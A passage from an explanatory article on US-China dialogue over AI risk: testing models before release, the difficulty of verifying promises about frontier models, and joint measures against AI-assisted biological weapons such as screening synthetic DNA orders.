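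McGuire himself sees some value in dialogue, because it could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. Bessent, too, sees room for cooperation despite his caution. In a speech on 10 November, he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries but expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two weeks later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the talks should next address what developers must do before releasing a system. Testing is a promising place to start because Chinese laboratories already do some of it, and neither country would have to slow down to compare methods.

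Quiet technical exchange is therefore more likely than further pressure to make Beijing take catastrophic risk seriously. American incidents gave the CAC's Wang Lihong concrete dangers to warn about, whereas American demands mostly drew attacks from state media. But the difficulty of verification seriously limits what exchange can achieve. To check a promise about a frontier model, inspectors might need its parameters, code and training data, and some Chinese experts already fear that joint testing would be a cover for spying. Testing a model only from the outside is less intrusive, but a company could show inspectors one model and secretly use another.

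For that reason, the easiest agreements would be ones that each country wants to carry out anyway. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group makes this point about farm trade in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, suggesting that relatively easy results can build trust. For AI, a ChinaFile contributor proposes measures against biological weapons. Both governments could require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, or require AI developers to build safeguards into their models against helping people make such weapons. DNA screening would not need access to anyone's model. It would also address a danger that Chinese officials have said much less about than cyberattacks, and that American pressure over chips has done nothing to reduce.
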